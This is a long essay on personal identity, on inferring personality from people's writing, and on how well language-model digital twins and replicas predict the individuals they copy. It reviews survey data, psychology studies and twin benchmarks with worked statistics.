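People's judgments of identity depend on the direction of a moral change as well as its size. Kevin Tobia tested this in 2015 with a story modelled on Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway foreman who survived an iron rod through his brain. The man in the story changed from kind to cruel in one version and from cruel to kind in the other. People were more inclined to say he was still the same person if he had improved.

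People probably judge improvements and declines differently because they believe everyone has a true self and that it is good. They then see an improvement as the real person emerging and a decline as the loss of that person. According to the *'True self' Journal Club*, researchers have found this belief even among Russians, who have a reputation for pessimism about human nature, and among Tibetan Buddhists, whose teaching denies that there is a self. People also see many non-human things as good at heart, so the belief may come from a general habit of thinking that things have a hidden essence.

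Parfit's young Russian fits this pattern. Once he wants to keep his land, his wife feels that the man she married is gone. If he had been a greedy landlord first and become a socialist in middle age, she might have said that he had finally become himself, even though the change would have been just as large.

The same belief could help explain why people underestimate ordinary change. Wright and colleagues suggest that people who improve may think they have discovered who they always were, and so not count the improvement as a change in personality. In many of the long studies, average scores for conscientiousness rise and those for anxiety fall, which most people would welcome. So the writer's personality could change a lot between 25 and 45 without anyone feeling that they had lost the person they knew.

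People might therefore judge a replica by the direction of its errors as well as their size. Suppose the writer scores 60 for agreeableness and a developer makes two replicas, one scoring 50 and the other 70. If Tobia's result carries over from people to copies, the writer's friends would be quicker to reject the ruder replica, and might take the kinder one for the writer in a good mood. A developer could then make a replica more acceptable by making it nicer, without making it more accurate.

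### Whether they mean identity or likeness

All these experiments depend on what people mean by "the same person". Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues (2022) object in *One but not the same* that the phrase has several uses in ordinary English, so the answers may not be about numerical identity. They point out that a story already treats Jim as one man if it uses "Jim" and "he" for him both before and after his accident. A participant who then answers that Jim isn't the same person probably means that his character has changed. Parfit's example of the woman who is "no longer the same person" since her accident uses the phrase in the same sense.

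Strohminger and Nichols note in a footnote that people often judge that somebody has partly survived a change, which they say fits the view that identity comes in degrees. But it fits equally well with the objection that people are judging likeness, which certainly comes in degrees. Schwenkler and colleagues reran Tobia's experiment and one of Strohminger and Nichols's, using names and pronouns in the questions instead of the phrase "same person". They found no evidence that the difference tested in either experiment affected people's judgments of identity.

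I find this objection convincing for the invented stories. The findings still have some value, because the relatives of dementia patients have lost something they care about even if nobody has ceased to exist. What they miss seems close to what Parfit thought we should care about, except that he gave no special place to moral traits.

### What philosophers think

Philosophers know the difference between identity and likeness, and they still disagree. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report a survey that 1,785 academic philosophers completed in 2020, 23% of those invited. On personal identity, 43.7% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view, 19.1% a biological view and 14.9% a further-fact view. (Respondents could choose more than one.)

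The PhilPapers survey also asked about two ways of copying someone. One was teletransportation, which destroys a person's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere from new matter. The other was mind uploading, which the survey described as a "brain replaced by digital emulation".

| | Survival | Death | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| Mind uploading | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |

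Philosophers who thought that people survive one tended to think that they survive the other, with a correlation of .65. The correlation between the psychological view and surviving an upload was only .36. The weaker correlation makes sense if many philosophers hold something like Parfit's narrow version of the psychological view, which requires the same brain.

Both questions assume a near-perfect copy. Anyone who thinks a complete emulation of the writer's brain would not be the writer is unlikely to accept a replica built from essays, so presumably well under 27.5% would think such a replica was the writer. Respondents also doubted that it would be conscious. Only 3.4% accepted that some current AI systems were conscious, though 39.2% accepted this for some future ones. They answered before today's chatbots existed, and some may have changed their minds since. Clark and Chalmers's idea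 of the extended mind had much more support, with 51.3% in favour and 37.1% against, but someone can accept Otto's notebook as part of Otto without thinking that it could replace him.

The first PhilPapers survey, in 2009, asked about personal identity and the teletransporter but not about uploading. To compare it with the 2020 survey, Bourget and Chalmers looked at similar departments in both years and, separately, at people who answered both times. The percentages from these analyses can't be compared directly with the full 2020 results, because Bourget and Chalmers used narrower groups of philosophers and handled skipped questions and multiple answers differently.

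| Answer | Similar departments, 2009 | Similar departments, 2020 | Same people, 2009 | Same people, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological view | 33.6% | 37.0% | 35.6% | 37.7% |
| Biological view | 16.9% | 15.3% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Further-fact view | 12.2% | 11.6% | 10.7% | 7.7% |
| Teletransporter: survival | 36.2% | 36.0% | 39.5% | 35.9% |
| Teletransporter: death | 31.1% | 34.3% | 32.9% | 33.8% |

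The psychological view gained a little support, but the belief that a person survives teletransportation became less common. Among the same people, the share choosing survival exceeded the share choosing death by 6.6 percentage points in 2009 but by only 2.1 in 2020.

Across all questions, most shifts among the same people were under two points by Bourget and Chalmers's measure. They think this tends to confirm that philosophers seldom change their views. But these are net shifts, so people who move in opposite directions cancel out. On the teletransporter question, survival's share fell by 3.6 points among these philosophers, so at least 3.6% of them gave a different answer in 2020. In principle all of them could have switched, because no answer had more than half the votes in either year. That is very unlikely, but only a count of individual switches could show how many did.

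### What a majority can settle

Surveys of the public or of philosophers can't settle whether the writer would survive as a replica, if the answer doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Bourget and Chalmers say that philosophers' views might be some guide to the truth if philosophy tends to converge on it, but they don't claim that it does.

Some of these judgments must also be wrong. The philosopher Joshua Knobe notes that people disagree with one another, hold contradictory views, and answer differently on different occasions. Many philosophers have therefore grown sceptical of using imaginary cases to study identity, and suspect that cognitive biases produce the answers. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* examines whether people really are inconsistent and, if so, whether they are biased or responding to a real feature of the cases. The preference for improvement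 looks like a bias if the question is whether someone exists, but more reasonable if the question is whether we have lost what we valued in them.

Surveys would matter much more if conventionalism were true. *Conventionalist Accounts of Personal Identity Over Time* (2024) reviews this view, which holds that who survives depends partly on people's own attitudes or practices. In a public version, a society might make it true that people had survived as replicas by treating the replicas as those people and letting them keep the originals' houses and marriages. A private version would leave more of the decision to the person copied, who might decide one way at 25 and another at 45.

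## What a person's writing reveals about their personality

Many people still have emails from twenty years ago, but few have personality test results from then. If software could work out trait scores from writing, it could use old emails to estimate how much someone's personality has changed since they were 25. It could also score text from a digital replica of that person on the same scale. So far, software is much better at recognising who wrote something than at estimating the writer's personality.

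### From word counts to language models

The oldest method counts words. A program has lists of words for categories such as family, negative emotion or the self ("I", "me", "my"), and calculates what share of a text's words falls into each. Researchers then check whether people who score higher on a trait use words from some categories more often. It is easy to see what such a program measures, but it ignores context, so "not a happy day" counts as a positive remark.

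A trained model learns for itself which words matter. Researchers collect texts and questionnaire scores from many people, turn each text into numbers *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, and let the program find the weights that best reproduce the scores:

$$\text{predicted score} = a + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots$$

Researchers then test the model on people who weren't in its training data. The numbers that represent a person's writing can be word counts or, in newer versions, an embedding, which is a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage.

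Facebook let researchers do this with tens of thousands of people. In 2013, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel predicted traits from the pages people had "liked". The correlations between their predictions and questionnaire scores ranged from .29 for conscientiousness to .43 for openness. In 2015, Gregory Park and colleagues used the wording of status updates and got an average correlation of about .38. That same year, Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell reported that predictions from likes agreed with people's self-ratings slightly better than their Facebook friends' ratings did (correlations of .56 and .49).

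With a correlation of .38, someone the program places above the median has about a 62% chance of being above it. Both traits in Kelly's study correlated more strongly than that over twenty years, so a questionnaire someone filled out twenty years ago seems to be a better guide to their traits than their current Facebook posts.

A researcher can paste someone's posts into a large language model and ask it to rate the author, or to fill in a questionnaire as the author would, without giving it any scored examples. In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users* (2024), Peters and Matz had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 infer traits from Facebook posts. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reports that these inferences correlated with self-ratings at .29 to .33, a little below the correlations for Park's trained model.

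### Guessing the average person

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* tests the questionnaire method on 125 Facebook users. Each had written at least 25 posts and had taken a personality test. Their posts came to an average of 867 words per person, less than a thousandth of the million-word record considered earlier. The test works like this:

1. The model receives a person's posts and an instruction to answer as their author.
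2. It responds to 60 statements, 12 for each trait, on a scale from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly". Some runs present all the statements together and others present them one at a time.
3. The researchers convert the answers into trait scores from 1 to 5 and measure how far these are from the person's own scores.

They tried GPT-4 and three much smaller models: Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral.

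A program can get a low error by guessing near the average, so the researchers compared the models with two baselines that use nothing the person wrote. The first was a random score drawn from the distribution among more than 130,000 people who took an online test around 2000. The second was the same model's default answers, which it gave when asked to fill in the questionnaire without any posts.

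A randomly drawn score is an easy baseline to beat, because two random people usually differ more than either differs from the average. If scores follow a bell curve, guessing with a random score gives a mean error of about 1.13 standard deviations, and guessing the group's average gives 0.80. The last column below uses this rule to estimate the error from giving all 125 people their group's average. The other columns show errors from the study, in points on the five-point scale.

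| Trait and model | With posts | Without posts | Random score | Group average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness, GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Openness, Gemma | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Agreeableness, GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Agreeableness, Llama | 0.68 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Neuroticism, Gemma | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.60 |

When given posts, the models always beat the random score. But Gemma did slightly better without posts, and Llama improved a lot mostly because its default answers were very poor. Even with posts, the models never had a smaller error than predicting the group average for everyone. They did not have access to that average, but errors at least that large are poor evidence that they can tell people apart.

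The researchers also split people into groups by their scores. GPT-4's overall error for openness was 0.50, but its error was about 1.1 for the lowest-scoring quarter, 0.4 for the middle half and 0.2 for the highest-scoring quarter. It was very accurate for the most open people, but did worse than the random baseline for the least open.

A program could produce this pattern without reading anything. Here are four invented people and two invented programs:

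| Person | Real openness | Program A | Error | Program B | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3.5 | 4.6 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Ben | 4.1 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| Dora | 4.3 | 4.6 | 0.3 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| Emil | 4.8 | 4.6 | 0.2 | 4.1 | 0.7 |

Program A gives everybody the same score. Its average error is about 0.5, and its errors for low, middle and high scorers match GPT-4's. Program B has a larger average error, but it puts all four people in the right order with the right gaps between them, and adding 0.7 to each of its scores would make them all correct. GPT-4 may not have behaved like Program A, but we can't rule that out from the errors alone. The researchers chose not to emphasise correlations because they can look weak when scores are bunched together. That concern is fair, but a correlation would have distinguished the two programs.

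Most of the models had the same trouble with unusual people, giving answers that were too close to the middle. The clearest exception was GPT-4 on agreeableness. In another test, the researchers gave each model the person's actual trait scores instead of the posts. Only GPT-4 gave answers that convincingly matched the scores, most clearly for extraversion and neuroticism. So models can have trouble answering as a particular person even when they don't have to infer that person's personality from text. A developer who puts the writer's test scores into a replica's prompt, as Wellyanto and colleagues did, can't assume that the replica's answers will match them.

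More text didn't reliably help either. When the researchers gave GPT-4 increasingly long portions of the six longest collections of posts, its errors sometimes fell, sometimes stayed level and sometimes rose. Gemma stopped giving valid answers beyond about 3,500 words. Six people are too few to settle whether more text helps, and nobody in the study had written anything like twenty years of essays.

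### Stronger models and better material

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the other three models were small even when they were new, but some newer models have done no better. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (2026), Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues used interviews with 518 adults that averaged 2,955 words each. When they simply asked GPT-5 mini for trait scores, the best correlation with self-ratings was .158 and most were close to zero.

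Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini on four-fifths of the interviews and testing it on the rest gave much better results. In the better of two runs, the correlations reached .718 for conscientiousness and .631 for agreeableness, though the correlation for openness was slightly negative. But the 518 people came from five earlier studies, of firefighters, patients with multiple sclerosis, people recovering from injuries or traumatic events, students and other adults. Each study had its own interview questions, so it would be easy to identify a speaker's group from the interview. If the groups differed in average conscientiousness, the model could do well by predicting each group's average, which would be another version of the average-person problem. Testing the model within each group would show how well it predicts differences between individuals.

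The most encouraging results come from people talking about their own lives. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven language models score personality from recordings of people's passing thoughts and daily video diaries. The scores agreed with self-ratings at least as well as other people's ratings usually do, and the average across models agreed best. In its press release, *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell*, the University of Michigan suggests that AI may understand a person better than close family and friends do, but acknowledges that the study didn't test the models against anybody's friends or family.

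Some of the same researchers then used six newer models, including GPT-5, to look for signs of mental health problems in the diaries. Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, report an average correlation of .42 between the models' assessments and people's own reports. The models had only about 1,800 words from each of the 108 participants, spread over about 15 recorded diaries. Zhu and colleagues had more words per person and a fairly recent model, yet had almost no success without fine-tuning. The two studies measured different things, but the comparison suggests that the kind of material matters more than its length. The diarists described each day's most significant event, how they behaved and how they felt, whereas 100,000 words of a writer's book reviews might contain nothing as useful.

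The diary scores also followed people's ups and downs from one day to the next, with a weaker correlation of .28. This is useful in a replica, since the writer's mood changes too, but it can make short records misleading about lasting traits. Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro two years of Facebook posts from 1,214 Italians, one year at a time. Even with both models' scores combined, the scores from one year correlated with those from the next at only .44 to .60. By this measure, people changed about as much in one year as Kelly's couples did in twenty. The Italians had posted only a few dozen times a year, so most of the apparent change probably came from what they happened to post. Using such scores to compare the writer at 25 and 45 would risk greatly exaggerating the difference.

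The two models' scores also matched each other far more closely than they matched the users' self-ratings. The correlation between the models was .58 to .83, but their combined scores correlated with self-ratings at only .18 to .31, even after correction for measurement error. Both models' scores may have reflected a public manner that the users didn't recognise in themselves, or the same stereotypes, such as those about people who post holiday photographs. In either case, agreement between models is weak evidence that their scores capture the writer's personality.

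### How language changes with age

Writing also changes with age in ways that many people share. Pennebaker and Stone (2003) analysed samples of speech and writing from over 3,000 people in 45 studies. Older people used more positive and fewer negative emotion words, referred to themselves less and used the future tense more. This fits the fall in neuroticism that many of the long studies found. But the samples came from different people at different ages, so some of the differences could be due to generation rather than ageing.

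Pennebaker and Stone also checked this in individual writers, using the collected works of ten novelists, playwrights and poets from the past 500 years. The New Republic's *Facebook Study* reports that six of them, including Wordsworth, George Eliot and Yeats, used "I" and similar words less as they aged, while Shakespeare used them more. Six out of ten is modest support. The "I" in a play belongs to a character, so Shakespeare may not be a real exception.

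If these trends hold for the writer, a replica trained mostly on essays they wrote at 25 might sound gloomier and more self-absorbed than they do at 45. People could also think the replica had captured the writer's personality when it had mainly captured their age.

### Recognising an author years later

Programs that identify authors look for consistent habits, such as how often a person writes "of" or where they put commas. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (Wang, 2023), a survey of the field, reports that one such program picked the right author out of 100,000 bloggers about one time in five. Predicting personality traits is harder because the program has to find habits that mean the same thing in everyone. For example, frequent semicolons can help identify a writer without indicating whether that writer is conscientious.

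These habits also change over time. *When Writing Style Drifts* (Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues, 2026) used texts from a German fan fiction site to test whether programs could tell if two texts had the same author. The programs were scored with F1, which combines the share of "same author" verdicts that are correct with the share of real matches the program finds. The score was 0.90 for reviews written less than a year apart and 0.69 for reviews written nine to ten years apart. For stories and forum posts, it fell by only about 0.08. A program that always answers "same author" scores 0.67 when half the pairs are real matches, so a program that scores 0.69 could be close to useless. But it could also be one that misses many matches and is usually right when it claims one.

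Wang's survey covers longer gaps. In one study of six French novelists, the recognition score fell from 0.949 to 0.811 when the texts were fifteen years apart. In another test, with an average gap of 15.6 years, the best system scored 0.792 on a measure close to accuracy. None of these tests reaches twenty years. If the novelists' score kept falling at the same average rate, it would be about 0.77 by then, but the fall may slow down. *Consistent yet Contextual* (Yadav, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that people writing on Reddit and email lists became much harder to recognise within the first two years, and that recognition declined more slowly after that.

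Yadav and colleagues also found that these authors' whole style had shifted, though their writing was as consistent as before and had about as many distinct manners. A real fingerprint from age 25 would still match at 45, but the linguist Andrea Nini, quoted by Wang, says that comparing a person's language to a fingerprint "is only valid if we consider a specific time window".

Some of what looks like personal style comes from the occasion. Wang describes a researcher who searched three million words by Tony Blair for his characteristic phrases and had to discard most of the candidates because they were typical of the kind of speech he was giving. A replica trained on the writer's newspaper columns might likewise mostly learn to sound like a columnist. Yadav and colleagues needed more than one style to describe 79% of the authors they studied, so a replica that used a single average of the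 writer's columns, emails and messages might sound like none of them.

Even with this drift, a writer's style can outlast their opinions. A writer may use the same sentence rhythms at 45 as at 25, but have become more conscientious and given up an earlier view of marriage. A replica trained on the early essays could then sound right to old friends while defending the abandoned view, and they might believe the replica because they recognised the style.

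## Digital replicas tested against the people they copy

A digital twin that imitates a person's sentence rhythms can fool old friends, so researchers usually test the content of its answers. They give the model some of the person's answers, have it predict the rest, and count how often its predictions match the person's actual answers.

Since people don't fully repeat their own answers either, the better studies question the same people again about two weeks later and divide the twin's accuracy by the people's own consistency:

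$$\text{normalized accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of a person's answers that the twin matches}}{\text{share of their own answers that people repeat}}$$

At 1, the twin predicts a person's answers as well as that person's second attempt does.

### Two hours of interview

The best-known test of this kind is reported in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). In it, 1,052 American adults each talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours. The interview had 99 scripted questions, beginning with the person's life story, and about 80 follow-up questions that the AI generated. Participants spoke about 6,500 words each. They then answered the General Social Survey and a Big Five questionnaire, played five games for real money and took part in five short experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the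 interview.

In the latest version of the study, the twins run on Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model than the GPT-4o used in the earlier analysis. Each prompt contains one person's material and up to four questions. The researchers dropped 27 survey questions that largely repeated interview questions, leaving 150.

| What the model had | Answers matched | Normalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, race and politics | 60.4% | 0.77 |
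| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 0.76 |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.88 |
| The interview | 69.4% | 0.88 |
| The interview and the other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |

People repeated 79.5% of their own answers, so the calculation for the last row is

$$\frac{0.728}{0.795} = 0.92$$

With GPT-4o, the same combination of interview and survey answers reached 0.86. (Park and two of his co-authors have since founded a company that sells simulations of this kind, though they designed the study and collected the data before that.)

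A score of 0.92 suggests a near copy. But a program that gave everyone the group's most common answer would match 59.3% of the answers, for a normalized accuracy of about 0.75, without knowing anything about anybody. It is more informative to measure from that starting point:

$$\frac{72.8 - 59.3}{79.5 - 59.3} = \frac{13.5}{20.2} \approx 0.67$$

The best twins close about two-thirds of the gap between knowing nothing about a person and matching the accuracy of the person's own second attempt. Twins given only the interview close half of it, and those given only age, gender, race and politics close about a twentieth. Using figures from an earlier version, Brunet estimated that the interview adds roughly 15 points of normalized accuracy over a demographic stereotype, but in the latest version it adds 11.

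Normalized accuracy can also exceed 1. If the writer is unsure about a question and says yes 80% of the time, two of the writer's answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A twin that always says yes will match 80% of the writer's answers, for a normalized accuracy of 1.18. Twins tend to answer more consistently than people. When Park and colleagues ran the interview twins of 200 people twice, the twins repeated 96% of their survey answers, while the people had repeated 80%.

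Much of the twins' success comes from facts that people mention in passing. Someone who says they have been on disability benefits for 17 years presumably has no supervisor at work, and a person who uses a credit union because they distrust banks has largely answered a question about confidence in banks. By the researchers' count, the interviews stated the answers to about 10% of the survey questions and stated or implied the answers to 41%. For questions about political attitudes and votes, they stated or implied only 26%. The wording mattered little, since a bullet-point summary of the interview did nearly as well as the transcript (68.7%). Randomly removing 80% of the interview lowered the score only to 67.1%.

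This is encouraging for people with short records that cover the right subjects. But a conventional statistical program, trained on other participants' answers to each question, matched 72.6% using only survey answers and demographic details. A twin can therefore do well on a survey like this without understanding the person in any ordinary sense.

The twins did much worse at predicting people's choices in the games, such as how much of $5 to give to another participant. Giving the model the interview or the survey answers didn't bring the twins any closer to people's choices, and predicting the average choice worked about as well. Within each game, the correlation between people's choices and those of their interview twins averaged .11, compared with .44 between people's own choices two weeks apart. Park and colleagues suspect that interviews reveal the values people express but not how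 they act on them when money is at stake.

### High accuracy with little knowledge of the person

Many other researchers use Twin-2K-500, a dataset that Olivier Toubia and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions about their backgrounds, personalities, reasoning and economic preferences, collected over four rounds of surveys. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original twins reached 71.7% accuracy, or 87.7% of people's own consistency. This implies that people scored about 82% when compared with themselves.

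These percentages aren't directly comparable to Park's, because accuracy measures in this line of work usually include partial credit for near misses. *Synthetic Personalities*, which uses such a measure, gives the example of a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5. The twin scores 0.83 for that answer, but would score 0 on an exact-match test like Park's. Even careless guesses get a fair amount of credit under this rule.

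How much became clear when a group at Columbia University tested twins of the Twin-2K-500 participants on 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. *Synthetic Personalities* gives these results:

| What the model had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 62.9% |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% |
| The full profile | 74.8% |

Digital twins given a person's full profile, with hundreds of answers, scored 1.4 points higher than twins given no information about the person. Their lead over twins given only 14 demographic facts was small enough to be chance. The correlation between twins and the people they copied, calculated separately for each outcome, averaged .197. At that level, a twin has about a 56% chance of placing the person it copies on the correct side of the median.

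Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found much the same with six other models. On 17 tasks from Twin-2K-500, accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, but most correlations on single questions were below .30, and on about half of the tasks the correlations were no better than chance. Correlations were much higher when the researchers compared each person's pattern of answers across several questions with their digital twin's. This is an easier test, because even strangers' patterns of answers are somewhat alike.

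Twins do better when the new questions resemble the old ones. *Synthetic Personalities* describes twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running survey that asked each person more than 900 questions in 2023 alone. On 183 questions withheld from the twins, the best accuracy was 78.8% and the best average correlation was .590, three times the Columbia group's figure. The panel covers work, family and household life, so answers to some questions are probably good predictors of answers to others. Likewise, on questions with ordered answers in the General Social Survey, the answers of Park's best twins correlated with people's answers at .64, not far below the .76 correlation between people's own answers when they took the survey twice.

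The German twins also did better when given a raw list of a person's past answers than when given a written summary of that person. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the correlation without changing the accuracy, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed that reasoning helped the twins distinguish between people.

### Right on average, wrong about individuals

Wang and colleagues show how a twin can look realistic without predicting how the person it copies differs from other people. They used twelve experiments from Twin-2K-500, each comparing two groups of people who answered different versions of a question. In the framing experiment, for example, one version presents outcomes as gains and the other presents equivalent outcomes as losses. They checked whether the twins reproduced the difference between the groups, and then whether the twins predicted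 which people in each group had given unusually high or low answers.

| Experiment | Difference between groups, people | Difference between groups, twins | Correlation within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.76 | 0.94 | .003 |
| Price to sell compared with price to buy | 1.68 | 1.35 | .072 |
| Sunk cost | −0.62 | 0.91 | .000 |
| Proportion dominance | 0.22 | −0.04 | .260 |

The differences are in standard deviations. Sunk cost is the tendency to persist with something because one has already paid for it, and proportion dominance is the tendency to judge a benefit by the share of people it helps rather than the number.

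The twins reproduced the framing effect quite well on average, but the correlation between their answers and those of the people they copied was only .003. Shuffling the twins' answers within each group would have left the averages unchanged and, judging by that correlation, lost hardly any information about individuals. Across the twelve experiments, the median correlation was .028. The highest was .260, for proportion dominance, where the twins' average difference was in the wrong direction.

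This affects whether twins can replace people in research. In the best case, the reduction in statistical uncertainty from adding twins is the square of the correlation:

$$0.26^2 \approx 0.07$$

Adding even an unlimited number of these twins to a study of 1,000 people would make it only about as informative as a study of 1,072 people. Wang and colleagues also simulated studies that had recruited 90% of the people they needed. They made 500 attempts at each experiment at its full original size, and the twins never made up for the missing 10%.

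The released twins used a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, so their results may understate what is possible now. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a new test with six models, including GPT-5.4, on what Democrats and Republicans think of each other. Knowing a person's political party helped, as expected, but the highest average correlation was only .22. People may also answer such questions inconsistently, as Park's participants did in the games, and a twin cannot predict careless answers.

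The correlation matters more than the average for a replica of the writer. A reader who asks the replica about rent control already knows roughly what people think of it and wants to know how the writer's view differs.

### Tamer and more rational than people

Digital twins' answers usually vary less than those of the people they copy, an effect researchers call compressed variance. The Columbia group found it in 94% of the outcomes it tested. Park and colleagues found that the answers of twins built from demographic details had only 70% of the normal spread, rising to 87% when the model had both the interview and the survey answers.

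Making the best possible guesses causes some compression. If the writer is two standard deviations more extraverted than average, and the record predicts extraversion with a correlation of 0.6, the guess with the smallest expected error is 0.6 × 2, or 1.2 standard deviations above average. A model that guessed this way for everyone would produce a group with only 60% of the real spread. It would make fewer errors overall, but it would make every unusual person seem more ordinary, a serious fault in a replica of someone readers value for being unusual.

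The twins' opinions also match their political ideology more closely than real people's do. The average correlation between an attitude and being liberal or conservative was .26 among Park's participants, .38 among the best twins, and .57 among twins given only demographic details. A replica of a liberal writer with one firmly conservative opinion may well lose that opinion unless the record includes it.

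Twins also fail by being too rational or too well informed. Zhang and Ma tested 16 familiar quirks of human judgment that the Twin-2K-500 participants had shown, and the six models reproduced between 5 and 11 of them. In one experiment, people estimate the number of African countries after seeing a high or a low number, which normally pulls their estimates towards it. The models were supposed to answer from each person's profile alone, but Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, for 99.95% of the twins.

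Another task asks people to guess repeatedly between two outcomes, one more likely than the other. The best strategy is to choose the more likely outcome every time, which only 30% of people did, while every model did. When asked about a vaccine that carries some risk, about 45% of people typically refuse it, but five of the models refused it between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time.

Every model repeated one human mistake, on the "Linda" problem. People read about a politically active woman and tend to judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. Zhang and Ma think such errors persist because they follow from what typically goes together in language. They also suggest that training models to be helpful and correct may suppress other human errors. A developer could perhaps instruct a replica to make more mistakes, but it would need to make the same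 mistakes as the writer, and few people record their mistakes.

Zhang and Ma also compared the twins' free writing with people's. Participants in another study had written down memories of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the twins wrote memories in their place. Twins given full questionnaire answers matched people's themes more closely than twins given only demographic details. But people still mentioned more people, places and other things by name, and their texts varied more in length. The twins had no samples of the person's own prose, so a replica trained on essays might match style better, but it would still have to invent any memories the essays didn't contain.

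### Telling a twin what year it is

A replica might stay accurate as a person changes if it could predict how events would affect that person's answers. Zhang and Ma tested part of this idea with a survey that followed Americans through the pandemic in sixteen waves, from April 2020 to January 2021. For each wave, they built replicas from people's demographic details and some of their answers, then had the replicas predict those people's other answers from the same wave.

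Across all sixteen waves, they then tested DeepSeek V4-Flash with prompts that gave the date, described the state of the pandemic, did both or did neither. Adding this information did not consistently improve the predictions.

For the tenth wave, dated 8 August 2020, the researchers used four models. Some prompts gave a past or future date, and others replaced COVID-19 with an invented "BEIGUO pandemic". Three models' accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point across the prompts. The fourth, gpt-oss-120b, did slightly worse with the invented pandemic or a past date. When asked about the date and events, the models usually gave those in the prompt, so they hadn't simply missed the information.

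Zhang and Ma think the models detect the date but give it little weight when they answer as a particular person. Another possible explanation is that the date added little information, because each twin already had that person's answers from the same wave, including answers about the pandemic. Accuracy could also have stayed stable while individual answers changed, if some improved and others got worse.

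On either explanation, the useful information about how people were thinking in August 2020 came from what they said that month. Suppose a developer builds a replica from the writer's record up to the age of 25 and adds to the prompt that twenty years have passed. The model might apply changes that are common with age, such as a rise in conscientiousness. It has no evident way to predict that this writer would give up a view of marriage at 35. Ten months is too short to test ageing itself, but if a replica barely responds to an invented pandemic, there is little reason to trust it to infer twenty years of personal history without new material from the writer.

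### Picking out the real Dennett

In an older kind of test, people try to tell the replica from the original. In 2023 Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser published the best-known example, using the GPT-3 replica of Daniel Dennett. They put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and collected four answers to each from the replica, without choosing the best ones. Judges saw all five answers to a question and tried to pick Dennett's, so a random guess had a 20% chance of being right.

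Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work identified his own answer, rather than one of the replica's, 51% of the time, although the researchers had expected about 80%. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the replica's answers more often than Dennett's. Readers of a philosophy blog did about as well as the experts, while ordinary research participants were right close to 20% of the time.

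If an expert recognises a share *k* of Dennett's answers and guesses blindly at the rest, then

$$k + 0.2\,(1 - k) = 0.51$$

which gives a *k* of about 0.39. (The real share is probably lower, since an expert can often rule out one or two answers before guessing.) This was impressive for a model from 2020.

The test measures how well people can detect the replica, not how often it states Dennett's views correctly. An answer that sounds like Dennett but defends a position he rejected could fool most judges, while a clumsy phrase could lead them to detect an answer that matches his position exactly. The ordinary participants' results reflect how little they knew of Dennett as much as they reflect the replica's quality. The researchers also did not have Dennett answer each question twice, which would have shown how often experts preferred one of his answers to the other. Without that baseline,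 the replica's score cannot be adjusted by division, as it is in a test of normalized accuracy.

### A twin's error beside twenty years of change

Park and colleagues' personality results allow a rough comparison between a twin and a person's earlier self. For each trait, they correlated the scores of the interview twins with the scores of the people they copied. The average was .56. People's own scores two weeks apart correlated at .86, and two runs of the same twins at .98, so the correlation without measurement error is

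$$\frac{0.56}{\sqrt{0.86 \times 0.98}} \approx 0.61$$

This is the same kind of figure as the correlation between the same people's trait scores twenty years apart, which for most traits is probably between .6 and .8 after correcting for measurement error.

| Compared with a person's trait scores now | Correlation | Chance of the same side of the median | Distance, if strangers are 1 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
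| The same person twenty years earlier | .60 to .80 | 70% to 80% | 0.63 to 0.45 |
| A twin from a two-hour interview now | .61 | 71% | 0.62 |

By this measure, the twin differs from its original about as much as people differ from themselves twenty years earlier, taking the lower end of the range for people. If the writer's traits have been fairly steady since age 25, the writer at 25 is a closer match for the writer today than the twin is.

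The figures come from different people and questionnaires, so small differences between the rows mean little. The distances also ignore shifts in the average and assume equal spread, but the interview twins' personality answers had only 79% of the normal spread. A twin with survey answers as well as the interview would probably come somewhat closer, since its scores had smaller errors. All the figures cover only five traits.

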